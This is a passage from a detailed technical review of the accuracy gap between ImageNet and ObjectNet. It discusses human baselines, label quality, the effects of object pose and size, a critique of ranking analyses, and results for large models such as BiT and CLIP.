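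Borji does not consider the 95% figure for human accuracy comparable with accuracy on box crops, because recognising an isolated object is a different task. A crop removes most of the surrounding context but shows which object to name, so people could score higher or lower than 95% on crops. Borji recommended measuring human accuracy on them.

The photographs that the annotators consistently got wrong mostly showed an unusual example of the object or an uninformative view of it, such as a ruler pointing straight at the camera. Neither is a labelling error. Barbu and colleagues had some reason to trust the labels, because each worker had to confirm that the picture showed the right kind of object. They also found that workers took either nearly all of their photographs correctly or nearly all incorrectly, so a puzzling picture from a reliable worker probably shows what its label says.

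### How long people need to look

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured human accuracy on cropped photographs from ObjectNet and ImageNet. Four of the team had also worked on ObjectNet. For each of 50 overlap classes, the team took 50 photographs from each dataset, 5,000 in all. They cropped each photograph to a square around the object without stretching it, and filled any part of the square beyond the photograph's edge with black.

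Each crop appeared on a screen for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a scrambled pattern to stop the viewer from processing the image further. The viewer then picked one of 50 class names, with no time limit. Online, seven workers saw each crop at each of six durations. Twelve people also took the test in a laboratory, on 200 of the crops.

With 10 seconds to look, people in the laboratory were nearly 100% accurate. Online workers scored about 10 points lower, which the group attributes to distraction. People scored almost the same on ImageNet and ObjectNet. *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early stage of this work, had also reported that ObjectNet is "not significantly harder for humans".

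These results are an optimistic ceiling for all 113 overlap classes, because the group picked 50 classes that were unlike one another and used only ObjectNet crops in which the object was centred and clear. It did not filter the ImageNet images in this way. The laboratory test also included only about 100 ObjectNet photographs, so it could easily have missed a problem that affects 1 or 2% of the collection.

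The study also comes closest to measuring an error rate for ObjectNet. After reviewing the answers, the researchers discarded 229 of the 5,000 images because they were mislabelled, unrecognisable or badly cropped, or because one worker had seen them twice. They kept 2,415 images from ObjectNet and 2,356 from ImageNet, which means they dropped 85 (3.4%) and 144 (5.8%) respectively. Not all of the 85 ObjectNet images had bad labels, but the selection of clear crops had probably removed some bad photographs before the count.

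### Classifiers on the same crops

Mayo and colleagues tested classifiers on these crops too, after retraining them on ImageNet photographs of the 50 classes.

| Classifier | ImageNet crops | ObjectNet crops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 50.2% | 30.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | 87.1% | 60.0% | 27.1 points |
| ResNet-152 | 90.3% | 64.5% | 25.8 points |

Borji compared cropped ObjectNet photographs with uncropped ImageNet ones. Here both sets are cropped the same way, and the gap still falls within his range of 25 to 35 points. This only roughly supports his estimate, because these classifiers chose from 50 dissimilar classes instead of 1,000.

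The ImageNet scores may also be too high, because the test crops came from ImageNet's validation set and the paper lists validation images among those used for retraining. But if the networks had memorised the test photographs, they should have scored closer to 100%.

The researchers then grouped the crops by the shortest viewing time at which at least half of the online workers recognised them. The next table gives ResNet-152's accuracy on each group.

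| Viewing time people needed | ImageNet crops | ObjectNet crops | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 milliseconds | 93.8% | 85.5% | 8.3 points |
| 50 milliseconds | 96.4% | 83.8% | 12.6 points |
| 100 milliseconds | 93.7% | 68.7% | 25.0 points |
| 150 milliseconds | 86.8% | 60.4% | 26.4 points |
| 250 milliseconds | 78.5% | 46.0% | 32.5 points |
| 10 seconds | 72.7% | 30.7% | 42.0 points |

Most of the gap comes from crops that people cannot recognise at a glance but do recognise eventually. Crops that most workers never got right, which would include most of those with wrong labels, are not in any of these groups, so unrecognisable photographs cannot explain the gaps in the table.

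ObjectNet has slightly more of the hardest crops, those in the 10-second group. For the published percentages to match whole numbers of images, that group must hold about 345 of the ObjectNet crops (14%) and 249 of the ImageNet crops (11%). According to Mayo and colleagues, the harder crops tend to show less typical objects, with worse lighting and more occlusion.

### What Borji saw while drawing the boxes

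Borji looked at every photograph in the overlap classes and concluded that "a large number" are hard even for people. He gives examples but no count, and describes this part of his analysis as somewhat anecdotal.

Besides the wrong labels on a pillow, a skirt and a tray, he found:

- a sock and a shovel largely hidden by the hands holding them
- a printer in dim light and a hammer in shadow
- a fan that looks different because it is spinning
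- a helmet and an orange unlike most others of their kind
- a pet food container that people can identify only by reading the writing on it

He shows 70 hard photographs in all, seven of them of printers. Seventy photographs would be 0.4% of the overlap photographs, but a few of these show objects outside the overlap classes, such as butter. He chose the 70 only to illustrate the problem, so the true share of hard photographs could be much larger.

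Borji also lists sets of objects that are easily confused:

- bath towels, bed sheets and dishrags or hand towels
- sandals, men's dress shoes and running shoes
- T-shirts, dresses, sweaters, suit jackets and skirts
- rulers, spatulas, pens and matches
- padlocks and combination locks
- envelopes and letters

Even a perfect recogniser would make some of these confusions. A padlock that opens with a combination belongs to both lock classes, but ObjectNet accepts only one. The towel classes differ mainly in size, which is hard to judge once a box crop has enlarged the towel and removed the bathroom around it. The 50 classes in the viewing-time study include at most one member of each set, except for rulers, spatulas and matches. The study's participants never had to choose between a padlock and a combination lock, which is the main reason to put the ceiling below their nearly perfect score.

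### One label for several objects

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the workers who checked ImageNet's pictures were told to ignore everything except the named object. The label may therefore not name the most prominent object. Borji reproduces a photograph labelled "picket fence" with a groom and a gown in the foreground.

ObjectNet's labels are better in this respect because the worker aimed the camera at the named object, but any other objects in the picture have no label.

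Even top-5 accuracy can be too strict when a picture shows many objects. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* lists eight classes for one ImageNet photograph originally labelled "computer mouse", including desk, keyboard, mobile phone and T-shirt.

Multi-label accuracy avoids this problem by accepting any class that people have listed for the photograph. Shankar and colleagues collected such lists for part of ImageNet in 2020. That year, Beyer and colleagues extended the idea to the whole validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* and called their measure ReaL accuracy.

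Estimates of the share of ImageNet photographs that need more than one label differ between studies. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites one relabelling study that found over 21% and another that found about 15%, with a further 6% too ambiguous to label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* reports 33.3%. Its annotators first marked every visible object, but found that the lists depended on how hard each person looked, so they marked only the objects that people notice at once.

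The choice of scoring can greatly affect measured accuracy. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that missing labels explain up to 60% of a classifier's top-1 errors, and that manufactured objects are affected more than living things. Yet *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* found that its new labels raised the accuracy of conventionally trained classifiers by at most 1.2%. Part of the difference probably arises because the new labels also make some answers wrong that were previously scored as right. The re-annotation project judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, and a classifier trained on ImageNet may have learned to repeat the same mistakes.

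Borji noted in 2021 that ObjectNet lacked such lists, and it still seems to lack them. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022) introduced a detection version of ObjectNet, but it has 5,875 boxes on 5,875 photographs, so it names only one object in each. The closest substitute may be Spoken ObjectNet, for which Mechanical Turk workers recorded spoken descriptions of the photographs. A description can mention several objects but need not mention all of them.

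Without these labels, nobody can say how much multi-label scoring would narrow the gap. It would raise accuracy on ImageNet too. ResNet-152 is wrong on 71% of ObjectNet's full photographs and on about 28% of ImageNet's in the same classes. If one in three of its ImageNet errors were correct labels for something else in the picture, multi-label scoring would raise its ImageNet accuracy by about 9 points. The gap would then narrow only if more than about one in eight of its ObjectNet errors were of this kind. The share on ObjectNet could well be higher than that, since its photographs contain somewhat more objects. But box crops already remove most of the other objects, so any gain from multi-label scoring would largely repeat the gain from cropping.

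### How much bad photographs can lower the score

A photograph that nobody could label correctly costs a classifier only the credit it would otherwise have earned. If the classifier fails on all such photographs, its accuracy on the rest is:

*accuracy on usable photographs = measured accuracy ÷ (1 − share of unusable photographs)*

ResNet-152 scored 29% on full photographs. If 5% of the photographs were unusable and the model got all of those wrong, it scored 30.5% on the rest. If 10% were unusable, it scored 32.2% on the rest. On box crops, where it scored about 39 to 44%, excluding the unusable images would add about 2 points if they made up 5% of the total and 4 to 5 points if they made up 10%.

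The larger figure is probably too high even for a collection with that many bad photographs. A classifier choosing between a padlock and a combination lock will sometimes be right, so removing such photographs would also remove some of its correct answers. A fair comparison would have to remove ImageNet's bad photographs too, which could raise the ImageNet score by as much or more.

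## How strong is the evidence that pose, viewpoint and background cause the drop?

Unusual poses make objects harder for classifiers to recognise, but Barbu and colleagues' analysis is weak evidence that such poses caused ObjectNet's drop. The group ranked rooms, viewpoints and rotations by accuracy within each class, which produces a gap between best and worst even if none of them matters. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 15 points for rooms, as large as the reported gap, and about 10 of the 15 points reported for viewpoints. Better evidence comes from computer-generated images in which an object turns while the camera stays at the same distance. In the largest comparison of this kind, classifiers lost about 30 points on average. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of pose on ObjectNet photographs cropped to the object.

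### Accuracy by room, viewpoint and rotation

The app assigned a room, a viewpoint and a rotation to every photograph, so Barbu and colleagues could compare ResNet-152's accuracy across them. For each overlap class, they calculated accuracy in each of the four rooms and sorted the rooms from best to worst. They then averaged the accuracies in each class's best room, then those in each class's second-best room, and so on. They did the same for viewpoints and rotations.

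Ranking within each class makes sense because a kitchen background may help a classifier recognise a teapot but cause it to misclassify a pillow. An average over all kitchen photographs could hide both effects.

Accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. The paper's chart caption gives 10 to 20 points. The group reasoned that a classifier unaffected by these conditions would score about the same in all of them, and concluded that the three together account for much of the drop.

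### Ranking creates a gap by itself

Suppose each photograph were randomly marked A, B, C or D, and the classifier could not see the mark. By chance, the photographs marked C might be the easiest in the chair class, and those marked A the easiest in the mug class. Ranking the letters within each class and averaging the results for the top-ranked letters would show a clear advantage for the "best letter", although the letters mean nothing.

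Averaging over 113 classes does not remove this advantage, because sorting puts each class's lucky letter first and its unlucky letter last. Averaging over more classes would make the false gap less variable, but would not shrink it.

The size of the false gap depends on how many photographs there are in each condition. An average overlap class has 164, or 41 per room. If ResNet-152's true accuracy is 29% in every room, its measured accuracy in one room will typically miss that figure by about 7 points:

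*sampling error = √(0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 41) ≈ 0.07*

The highest and lowest of four such measurements differ on average by 2.06 times the sampling error, or about 15 points. For three measurements, the multiplier is 1.69. The table shows the same calculation for viewpoints and, for illustration, for rotations sorted into five equal groups.

| Condition | Photographs in each | Sampling error | Gap from chance alone | Reported gap |
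|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rooms | 41 | 7 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| 3 viewpoints | 55 | 6 points | 10 points | 15 points |
| 5 groups of rotations | 33 | 8 points | 18 points | 20 points |

The number of rotation groups is a guess because the paper's text does not give it. It cannot be 50, the number of rotations the app requested, because each class would then have only about three photographs per rotation, and chance alone would put the best rotation about 90 points above the worst. The reported gap of 20 points must therefore describe a coarser grouping or only part of the ranking. The researchers also warn that some classes lack some rotations and that the later bins in their chart contain few images per class.

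The calculation assumes that every class has 164 photographs, spread evenly over the conditions, and that the classifier gets 29% of them right. But accuracy varies widely between classes, and it fluctuates less by chance in very easy or very hard ones. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points across classes, the gaps from chance would fall to about 13 points for rooms and 9 for viewpoints. The calculation also treats each photograph as an independent trial. If a worker took several pictures of the same mug in the same kitchen, those pictures would not be independent, and the gaps from chance would be larger.

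Chance and real effects do not simply add up. If the real differences between conditions are also roughly bell-shaped, the squares add instead:

*reported gap² ≈ real gap² + gap from chance²*

For viewpoints, this leaves a real gap of about 11 or 12 points, so viewpoint probably did affect accuracy. For rooms, it leaves a gap of between zero and about 7 points. The weakness in the method therefore reduces the support for the group's explanation, but it doesn't show that pose or background has no effect on accuracy.

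A simple check would have been to shuffle the room labels among each class's photographs and repeat the ranking. The gap that remained would be the part due to chance.

### Did favourable conditions restore accuracy?

Barbu and colleagues also claimed that choosing only the better-performing conditions "mostly restored" accuracy to its ImageNet level. This claim matters more than the separate gaps because it suggests that nothing else is needed to explain the drop.

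In their reply to the paper's referees, the group wrote that they had selected ObjectNet images with the same biases as ImageNet, and that accuracy on this subset reached human level. They added that the three controlled biases overwhelm other biases that might help a classifier.

Neither the paper nor the reply gives the accuracy on the subset, the conditions chosen or the number of photographs left. Human accuracy was about 95% in the group's pilot, well above ResNet-152's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, so the reply presumably used top-5 accuracy for its comparison.

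The two descriptions also suggest different experiments. If the group picked upright objects in their usual rooms without looking at the scores, a recovery to ImageNet's level would be strong evidence that pose, viewpoint and background cause the drop. If the group instead picked whichever conditions scored best, as the paper describes, the subset would look easier partly through luck. Choosing each class's best room and best viewpoint would raise ResNet-152's measured accuracy from 29% to about 41% even if room and viewpoint had no effect.

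The subset must also have been small. Limiting the photographs to one room and one viewpoint leaves about 14 per class, and keeping only a fifth of the rotations reduces that to about three.

Even taken at face value, the reported gaps between conditions are only just large enough to restore accuracy to its ImageNet level. ResNet-152's 29% is an average over all conditions, so moving to the best condition gains less than the full difference between worst and best. If accuracy is evenly spaced across conditions, the three gains are about 7.5, 10 and 7.5 points, which would bring accuracy to 54%, compared with roughly 69 to 74% on ImageNet. If one condition of each kind is good and all the others are equally bad, the gains could total about 41 points, enough to reach the ImageNet level. Both estimates assume that the gains add up, and neither subtracts the part due to chance.

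Choosing photographs with ordinary poses might reduce the share in which hands cover the objects. The group acknowledged in its reply that people are more likely to hold objects of certain shapes when photographing them from certain angles. Choosing by pose might also favor photographs in which the objects appear larger, since a broom seen from the side fills more of the picture than one pointing at the camera.

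### Turning an object while the camera stays put

Computer graphics avoid most of these problems because researchers can rotate an object without changing anything else. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, used 3D models of 17 objects, each belonging to an ImageNet class. They placed each object near the centre of the picture, set its distance from the camera by hand, and rotated it in two-degree steps around three axes. With three backgrounds for each object, this produced 27,540 images.

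They tested 38 networks. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 points lower in other poses than when the object was within 10 degrees of upright, with an average drop of 29.5 points. Networks trained only on ImageNet, like those in the ObjectNet paper, were among the least accurate on the turned objects. Accuracy was lowest when objects were rotated 90 degrees.

These losses do not depend on ranking conditions by their scores, so they avoid the flaw in the ObjectNet analysis. But they may be larger than the losses on ordinary photographs, because Abbas and Deny kept only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, which left room for a large drop. Only six of the 17 objects resemble ObjectNet's household objects: three chairs, a park bench, a table lamp and a mountain bike. The rest include a tank, an airliner and a hammerhead shark. The object's share of the image also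 varies even though the camera distance is fixed, since a bench covers less of the image when seen from one end than from the front.

The background also affected accuracy, at least for the weaker networks. They were more accurate when the background stayed upright behind a tilted object than when the whole image was tilted, and they lost accuracy when only the background was rotated. Abbas and Deny infer that these networks use features of the background to identify the object, which fits part of the ObjectNet group's explanation.

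The loss was much smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 images in ten classes from CO3D, a collection of videos that workers made by walking around everyday objects. Accuracy on these images averaged 5.2 points lower than on the same classes in ImageNetV2, a newer test set built to resemble ImageNet. Abbas and Deny suggest that the workers may not have captured the most unusual views. The objects presumably stayed the right way up, so the result is better evidence about ObjectNet's viewpoints than about its rotations. The CO3D and ImageNetV2 images also differ in ways other than the angle.

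### Pose compared with size

In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of both pose and object size, so their study helps compare the two sides' explanations. They placed 3D models from 54 classes, with 50 objects in each, on photographic backgrounds. They further trained 11 pretrained networks on images showing the objects in one standard setting. They then tested the networks on new objects from the same classes, first in the standard setting and then with one property changed at a time.

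| Property changed | Average loss, only last layer retrained | Average loss, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 points | 50.0 points |
| Background | 26.2 points | 22.1 points |
| Size | 22.7 points | 20.2 points |
| Position | 5.8 points | 6.4 points |
| Colour of the lighting | 2.1 points | 3.2 points |

Changing an object's pose lowered accuracy about twice as much as changing its size, but changing size still lowered it by more than 20 points. The experiment therefore supports both Barbu and colleagues' view that pose and background matter and the objection that they should have controlled object size. Changing position lowered accuracy only slightly, which suggests that off-centre objects explain little of the ObjectNet drop.

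The accuracy losses that Ibrahim and colleagues measured do not transfer to ObjectNet. Their networks had learned these classes mainly from one standard pose, whereas ImageNet shows most objects from many angles, so the pose loss is probably too large an estimate for ObjectNet. The comparison between pose and size also depends on how far they varied each one. A full turn is a bigger change than a slight reduction in size, and the two have no common scale.

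Pose and size can also act together, which makes it harder to divide the gap between them. When Abbas and Deny turned objects around all three axes and also shrank them, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points compared with upright objects at normal size. For most networks, a simple rule predicted the combined result well:

*chance of being right on a small, turned object = chance when it is only small × chance when it is only turned*

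Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of ordinary pictures, and small size and unusual pose each make it miss 30% of the pictures it would otherwise get right. Its accuracy falls to 49% with one problem and to about 34% with both. Correcting either problem alone recovers about 15 points, but correcting both recovers about 36. That is about 6 points more than the two separate gains combined, and those points can't be attributed to either cause alone. If size and pose combine this way in ObjectNet, box crops could recover a substantial part of the drop and pose could still be a major cause of it.

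### People recognise the same turned objects

Accuracy could also drop because some views contain too little information for anyone to name the object. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* by showing people and networks the same 147 images of 3D models without any background. Each image came with two possible names.

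Five image classifiers averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on turned ones, where guessing would give 50%. People with unlimited time scored 98.0% and 98.9%, respectively. The classifiers scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects tilted by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the images does not explain their failures.

About half of the turned images were chosen because another network, EfficientNet, had got them wrong, which makes the test unfair to networks. On the other half, which EfficientNet had classified correctly, the five classifiers still averaged only 80.0%, while people were nearly perfect. That gap is good evidence of a real weakness, because a similar network could recognise those images.

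People needed time to recognise turned objects well. When Ollikka and colleagues showed each image for only 40 milliseconds and then covered it with a noise pattern, people scored 90.2% on upright objects but 69.8% on turned ones. At 150 milliseconds, the latter score rose to 88.4%. Unusual poses could therefore be one reason the gap in Mayo and colleagues' study was widest on crops that people needed longer to recognise.

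### Pose in cropped ObjectNet photographs

The evidence lacks a measurement of how pose affects accuracy on ObjectNet's own photographs once each object fills the frame. Borji broke down his bounding-box results by class but not by rotation, viewpoint or room, so he did not test his explanation that viewpoints and rotations cause part of the remaining gap.

In his closest experiment, he rotated the test pictures in the plane of the image and tested the three small networks he had trained on COCO photographs. The network trained on cut-out objects performed best, as it had with changes in scale, but rotating a flat picture does not show a new side of the object.

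Researchers could do the missing analysis without new photographs. Borji's boxes for the 18,574 overlap photographs are public, and Barbu and colleagues wrote that per-image annotations were available on the project's website. To avoid the ranking problem, a tester could find each class's best room, viewpoint and group of rotations on half of the crops, then measure the differences on the other half, so that lucky results in the first half wouldn't inflate the measured differences.

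An even simpler test would be to define each object's usual pose in advance and compare the crops that show it with the rest. Even if only a tenth of the crops did, that would be about 1,860 pictures, enough to measure the overall difference in accuracy to within two or three points.

Such a test would probably underestimate the effect of pose, because the annotations record the rotation the app requested, and workers matched it only roughly. The "usual" and "unusual" groups would each contain some photographs that belong in the other.

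## Does the gap persist in models trained on far more data?

The gap persists, but more training data makes it much smaller. A large network trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million images scored 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. After training on about 300 million images, the same kind of network scored 29 points lower. Cropping ObjectNet images to Borji's boxes raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points with either training set. The best version of CLIP scored within 4 points of its ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet, but its ImageNet accuracy was modest, and the gap widened to 19 points when OpenAI fitted the model to ImageNet.

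### Big Transfer, with and without boxes

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) trained the same networks on three collections of labelled photographs. BiT-S was trained on the usual ImageNet training set, BiT-M on the 14.2 million images in the full ImageNet collection, and BiT-L on JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. Software assigned JFT's labels, and about a fifth of them are wrong.

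The table gives top-1 accuracy for the largest network, a ResNet-152 with layers four times as wide as usual. The ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes, and the ObjectNet scores cover the 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet.

| Version | ImageNet | ObjectNet, full photographs | Gap | ObjectNet, boxes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-S | 81.3% | 36.0% | 45.3 points | 41.6% | 39.7 points |
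| BiT-M | 85.4% | 47.0% | 38.4 points | 52.8% | 32.6 points |
| BiT-L | 87.5% | 58.7% | 28.8 points | 63.8% | 23.7 points |

The paper's top-5 scores on boxes are 64.4%, 76.0% and 85.1%, which match the leaderboard HyperAI published. On full photographs the scores are 57.0%, 69.0% and 80.0%, so the gain from boxes falls from 7.4 points for BiT-S to 5.1 for BiT-L.

Apart from that decline, the results don't suggest that more data makes cropping less useful. The top-1 gain for the largest network hardly changes. Across the five network sizes, the average gain is about 5.1 points for BiT-S, 6.3 for BiT-M and 5.4 for BiT-L. (The BiT-L average leaves out one network, whose full-photograph scores are identical to those of a network three times as wide. The scores are probably a copying error, since they would mean that cropping lowered the network's accuracy by 5.5 points.) Cropping corrected about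 9% of the largest network's top-1 errors for BiT-S and 12% for BiT-L.

BiT-S gained only 5.6 points from the boxes, compared with 20 to 30 in Borji's own runs and 10 to 15 over the published scores. Since BiT-S and Borji's classifiers learned from the same images, the difference might come from how the photographs were prepared. Kolesnikov and colleagues shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 512 pixels and kept the middle 480 by 480. The example object from earlier sections would then be 128 pixels across instead of 64, before any cropping to a box. They also adjusted the networks at the higher resolution, which reduces the mismatch in object size between training and testing, and used GroupNorm, which Yung and colleagues later found more accurate on small objects. Together, these choices leave less for a box to correct.

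More data helped only if the network was large enough. Moving from the smallest network to the largest added 5 points on ObjectNet with ImageNet alone and 21 points with JFT-300M.

The group also tested whether extra data helps with unfamiliar backgrounds. They pasted 81 cut-out objects onto 41 backgrounds, making 3,321 pictures, and scaled each object so that its longest side was 80% of the background's width, which ruled out small objects as the problem. Networks trained only on ImageNet stopped improving on these pictures as they grew more accurate on ImageNet, while networks trained on more data kept improving. The ImageNet-only networks also named objects that were absent but would have suited the background. This fits Barbu and colleagues' view that classifiers had learned to rely on familiar settings, and it suggests that broader training reduces this reliance.

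### Effective robustness

BiT-L is more accurate than BiT-S on ImageNet too, so part of its improvement on ObjectNet may simply reflect a better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that separates the two:

*effective robustness = accuracy on the new test set − accuracy predicted from the ImageNet score*

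The prediction comes from a straight line that the group fitted to results from 78 ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet, plotting each one's ObjectNet accuracy against its accuracy on the same 113 classes in ImageNet. Both axes use log-odds, ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)), because a gain of one percentage point means more at 95% than at 50%. The line has an r² of 0.95, meaning that ImageNet accuracy accounts for 95% of the variation in ObjectNet accuracy between these classifiers on this scale. A classifier on the line has an effective robustness of zero, even if its accuracy is high on both datasets.

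A rough version of this calculation for BiT uses a slope of about 1.4 for the line, based on the scores of AlexNet and ResNet-50 in Taesiri and colleagues' tests. BiT-S scored 36.0% on full ObjectNet photographs. From that starting point, the ImageNet scores of the other two models predict about 46% for BiT-M, which scored 47.0%, and about 52% for BiT-L, which scored 58.7%. By this estimate, higher ImageNet accuracy accounts for most of the improvement from BiT-S to BiT-L, and 6 or 7 points are extra. This split is approximate because the slope comes from older classifiers and a different test procedure.

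Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 86 that researchers had designed or trained to be more robust. On natural photographs, only training on more varied data helped with any consistency, and it did not always work. On ImageNetV2, for example, one network trained on JFT-300M gained 1.1 points of effective robustness and another lost 0.2.

More of the same data did not help either. When the group trained classifiers on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change. They concluded in 2020 that even 1,000 times more data would be far from closing the gaps, though CLIP came much closer a year later.

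### CLIP's 4-point gap

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (OpenAI, 2021) describes CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. Training adjusted both networks so that an image and its own caption produced similar lists of numbers, and mismatched pairs produced different ones. To classify a photograph, a tester writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a teapot", and picks the class whose text matches the photograph best. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the classes.

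The model can also be used in the ordinary way, by training an output layer on ImageNet's labelled images and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This is called a linear probe. The next table compares both versions with other classifiers, again with 1,000 classes for ImageNet and 113 for ObjectNet.

| Classifier | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, trained on ImageNet only | 77.2% | 36.6% | 40.6 points |
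| FixResNeXt-101, first trained on Instagram photographs | 86.4% | 57.8% | 28.6 points |
| Noisy Student, which also used JFT-300M | 88.3% | 68.5% | 19.8 points |
| CLIP, linear probe | 85.4% | 66.2% | 19.2 points |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 72.3% | 3.9 points |

ResNet-101 and zero-shot CLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP scores almost 36 points higher on ObjectNet. Their ImageNet accuracies are too similar to explain that gap, so nearly all of it is effective robustness. The ResNet-101 scores come from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, and the other scores come from the CLIP paper.

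The small gap also depends on CLIP's rather low ImageNet score. Training the output layer raised that score by 9.2 points and lowered the ObjectNet score by 6.1. Zero-shot CLIP had used ObjectNet's own class names, and switching to ImageNet's names, with classes combined where necessary, accounts for 2.3 of the 6.1 points. Fitting the model to ImageNet accounts for the other 3.8. With ImageNet's names, zero-shot CLIP would score 70.0% on ObjectNet, and the gap would be 6.2 points instead of 3.9.

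OpenAI did not know why fitting the new layer to ImageNet helped so much on ImageNet but not on other test sets, except the closely similar ImageNetV2. One possibility it raised was that the layer learned patterns that hold only in ImageNet's photographs. CLIP's advantage in effective robustness faded as OpenAI increased the number of labelled examples from 1 to 128 per class.

The same happens when researchers retrain more than the output layer. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024) reports that a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, scores 68.3% on ImageNet and 54.2% on ObjectNet without further training. Combining its predictions with those of a copy retrained on ImageNet raised the scores to 82.2% and 54.9%. The gap almost doubled, from 14.1 to 27.3 points, even though the combined classifier was more accurate on both tests.

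In its zero-shot test, CLIP chooses from 113 possible answers on ObjectNet and 1,000 on ImageNet, which also favours ObjectNet. Using the same 113 choices for both datasets would probably raise the ImageNet score and widen the gap.

### Framing and model size still matter

CLIP's ObjectNet score varies a good deal with how it is tested. Taesiri and colleagues measured 66.3% for CLIP ViT-L/14, while OpenAI's 72.3% is for a version that takes larger images (336 pixels wide). The wording of the class descriptions may also have differed. A fixed zoom also lowers CLIP's score, as noted earlier.

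A comparison of two smaller CLIP models suggests that fine detail still matters. ViT-B/32 divides an image into patches 32 pixels wide, and ViT-B/16 uses patches 16 pixels wide, so an object 64 pixels across covers about four patches in the first model and 16 in the second. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* reports that ViT-B/32 scores 63.3% on ImageNet and 43.5% on ObjectNet. ViT-B/16 scores 5.0 points higher on ImageNet and 10.7 points higher on ObjectNet. Small objects would produce this pattern, but ViT-B/16 also does more computation per image, which could help with unusual poses too.

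CLIP's best score is also well below the maximum possible on box crops, which is perhaps 90 to 95%. The model nearly matches its own ImageNet accuracy but still misses many objects that people would recognise.

### Captions or varied images?

CLIP differs from older classifiers both in its training images and in learning from sentences instead of a fixed list of labels. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tests these differences separately using ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet photographs paired with text. Some models were trained on the text, as CLIP is, and others on ordinary class labels. On most of the test sets, which included ObjectNet, both kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Learning from captions made little difference when the photographs were the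 same, so the variety of CLIP's images is the likelier cause of its robustness.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results agree. They trained ViT-B/32 on about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. The model scored 62.1% on ImageNet and 44.8% on ObjectNet. Adding ImageNet's training images to the training data raised the ImageNet score to 68.7%, but the ObjectNet score fell slightly to 44.0%.

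The choice of training images seems to matter more than their number. Training on 100 million images selected for similarity to six common test sets gave 43.6% accuracy on ObjectNet, almost the same as the 43.9% from the full 400 million. But ObjectNet was one of the six, so the selection used the test photographs and would not be a fair way to build a classifier for them.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

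Recent models have continued to score higher on ObjectNet. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several of them by training an output layer on ImageNet and testing it on other datasets. DINOv3, which is trained on images without captions or labels, scored 13 points higher on ObjectNet than its predecessor, DINOv2. It also scored higher than SigLIP 2 and slightly lower than the leader, Perception Encoder, both of which are trained on captioned images. This is further evidence that captions are not essential for high accuracy on ObjectNet.

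A gain of 13 points in one generation also means that DINOv2 scored far below the maximum on ObjectNet, which the paper still lists among its hard tests. All these models had an output layer fitted to ImageNet. Fitting that layer widened CLIP's gap, so some gap probably remains in this kind of test.

*Perception Encoder* (2025) says that the version of ObjectNet researchers normally use to measure robustness is a reduced one. It treats this as a bias and adds a test with all 313 classes for comparison. Zero-shot models can be tested on all 313 because they need only the class names. Scores on the two versions are not comparable. The retrained ResNet-152 scored 19 points lower on all 313 classes than on the reduced version's 113.

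Testers may also be able to avoid some of the framing problem with newer models. *SigLIP 2* (2025) describes a variant, NaFlex, that accepts images at several resolutions and keeps their original proportions. A tester could give NaFlex a phone photograph without squashing it or cutting off the top and bottom.

Not every comparison still includes ObjectNet. *IronViT* (September 2026) tests zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and four related datasets, but not on ObjectNet. Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 had the highest average accuracy in those tests.

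### Could the training data contain ObjectNet?

A model trained on much of the web may have seen the test photographs or very similar ones. The original CLIP cannot have trained on copies, because OpenAI assembled its training images before ObjectNet's photographs existed. OpenAI's duplicate detector also found no overlap.

That argument does not cover training sets assembled after ObjectNet's release in 2019. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore searched LAION-400M for near-duplicates of ObjectNet's overlap photographs and found none. They did find 1,553 among the 50,889 drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, so the method can detect copies. It may still miss some. It compares images by the numbers that a CLIP model assigns to them, and OpenAI abandoned a similar approach because it overlooked certain near-duplicates, especially resized images with fine textures such as fur.

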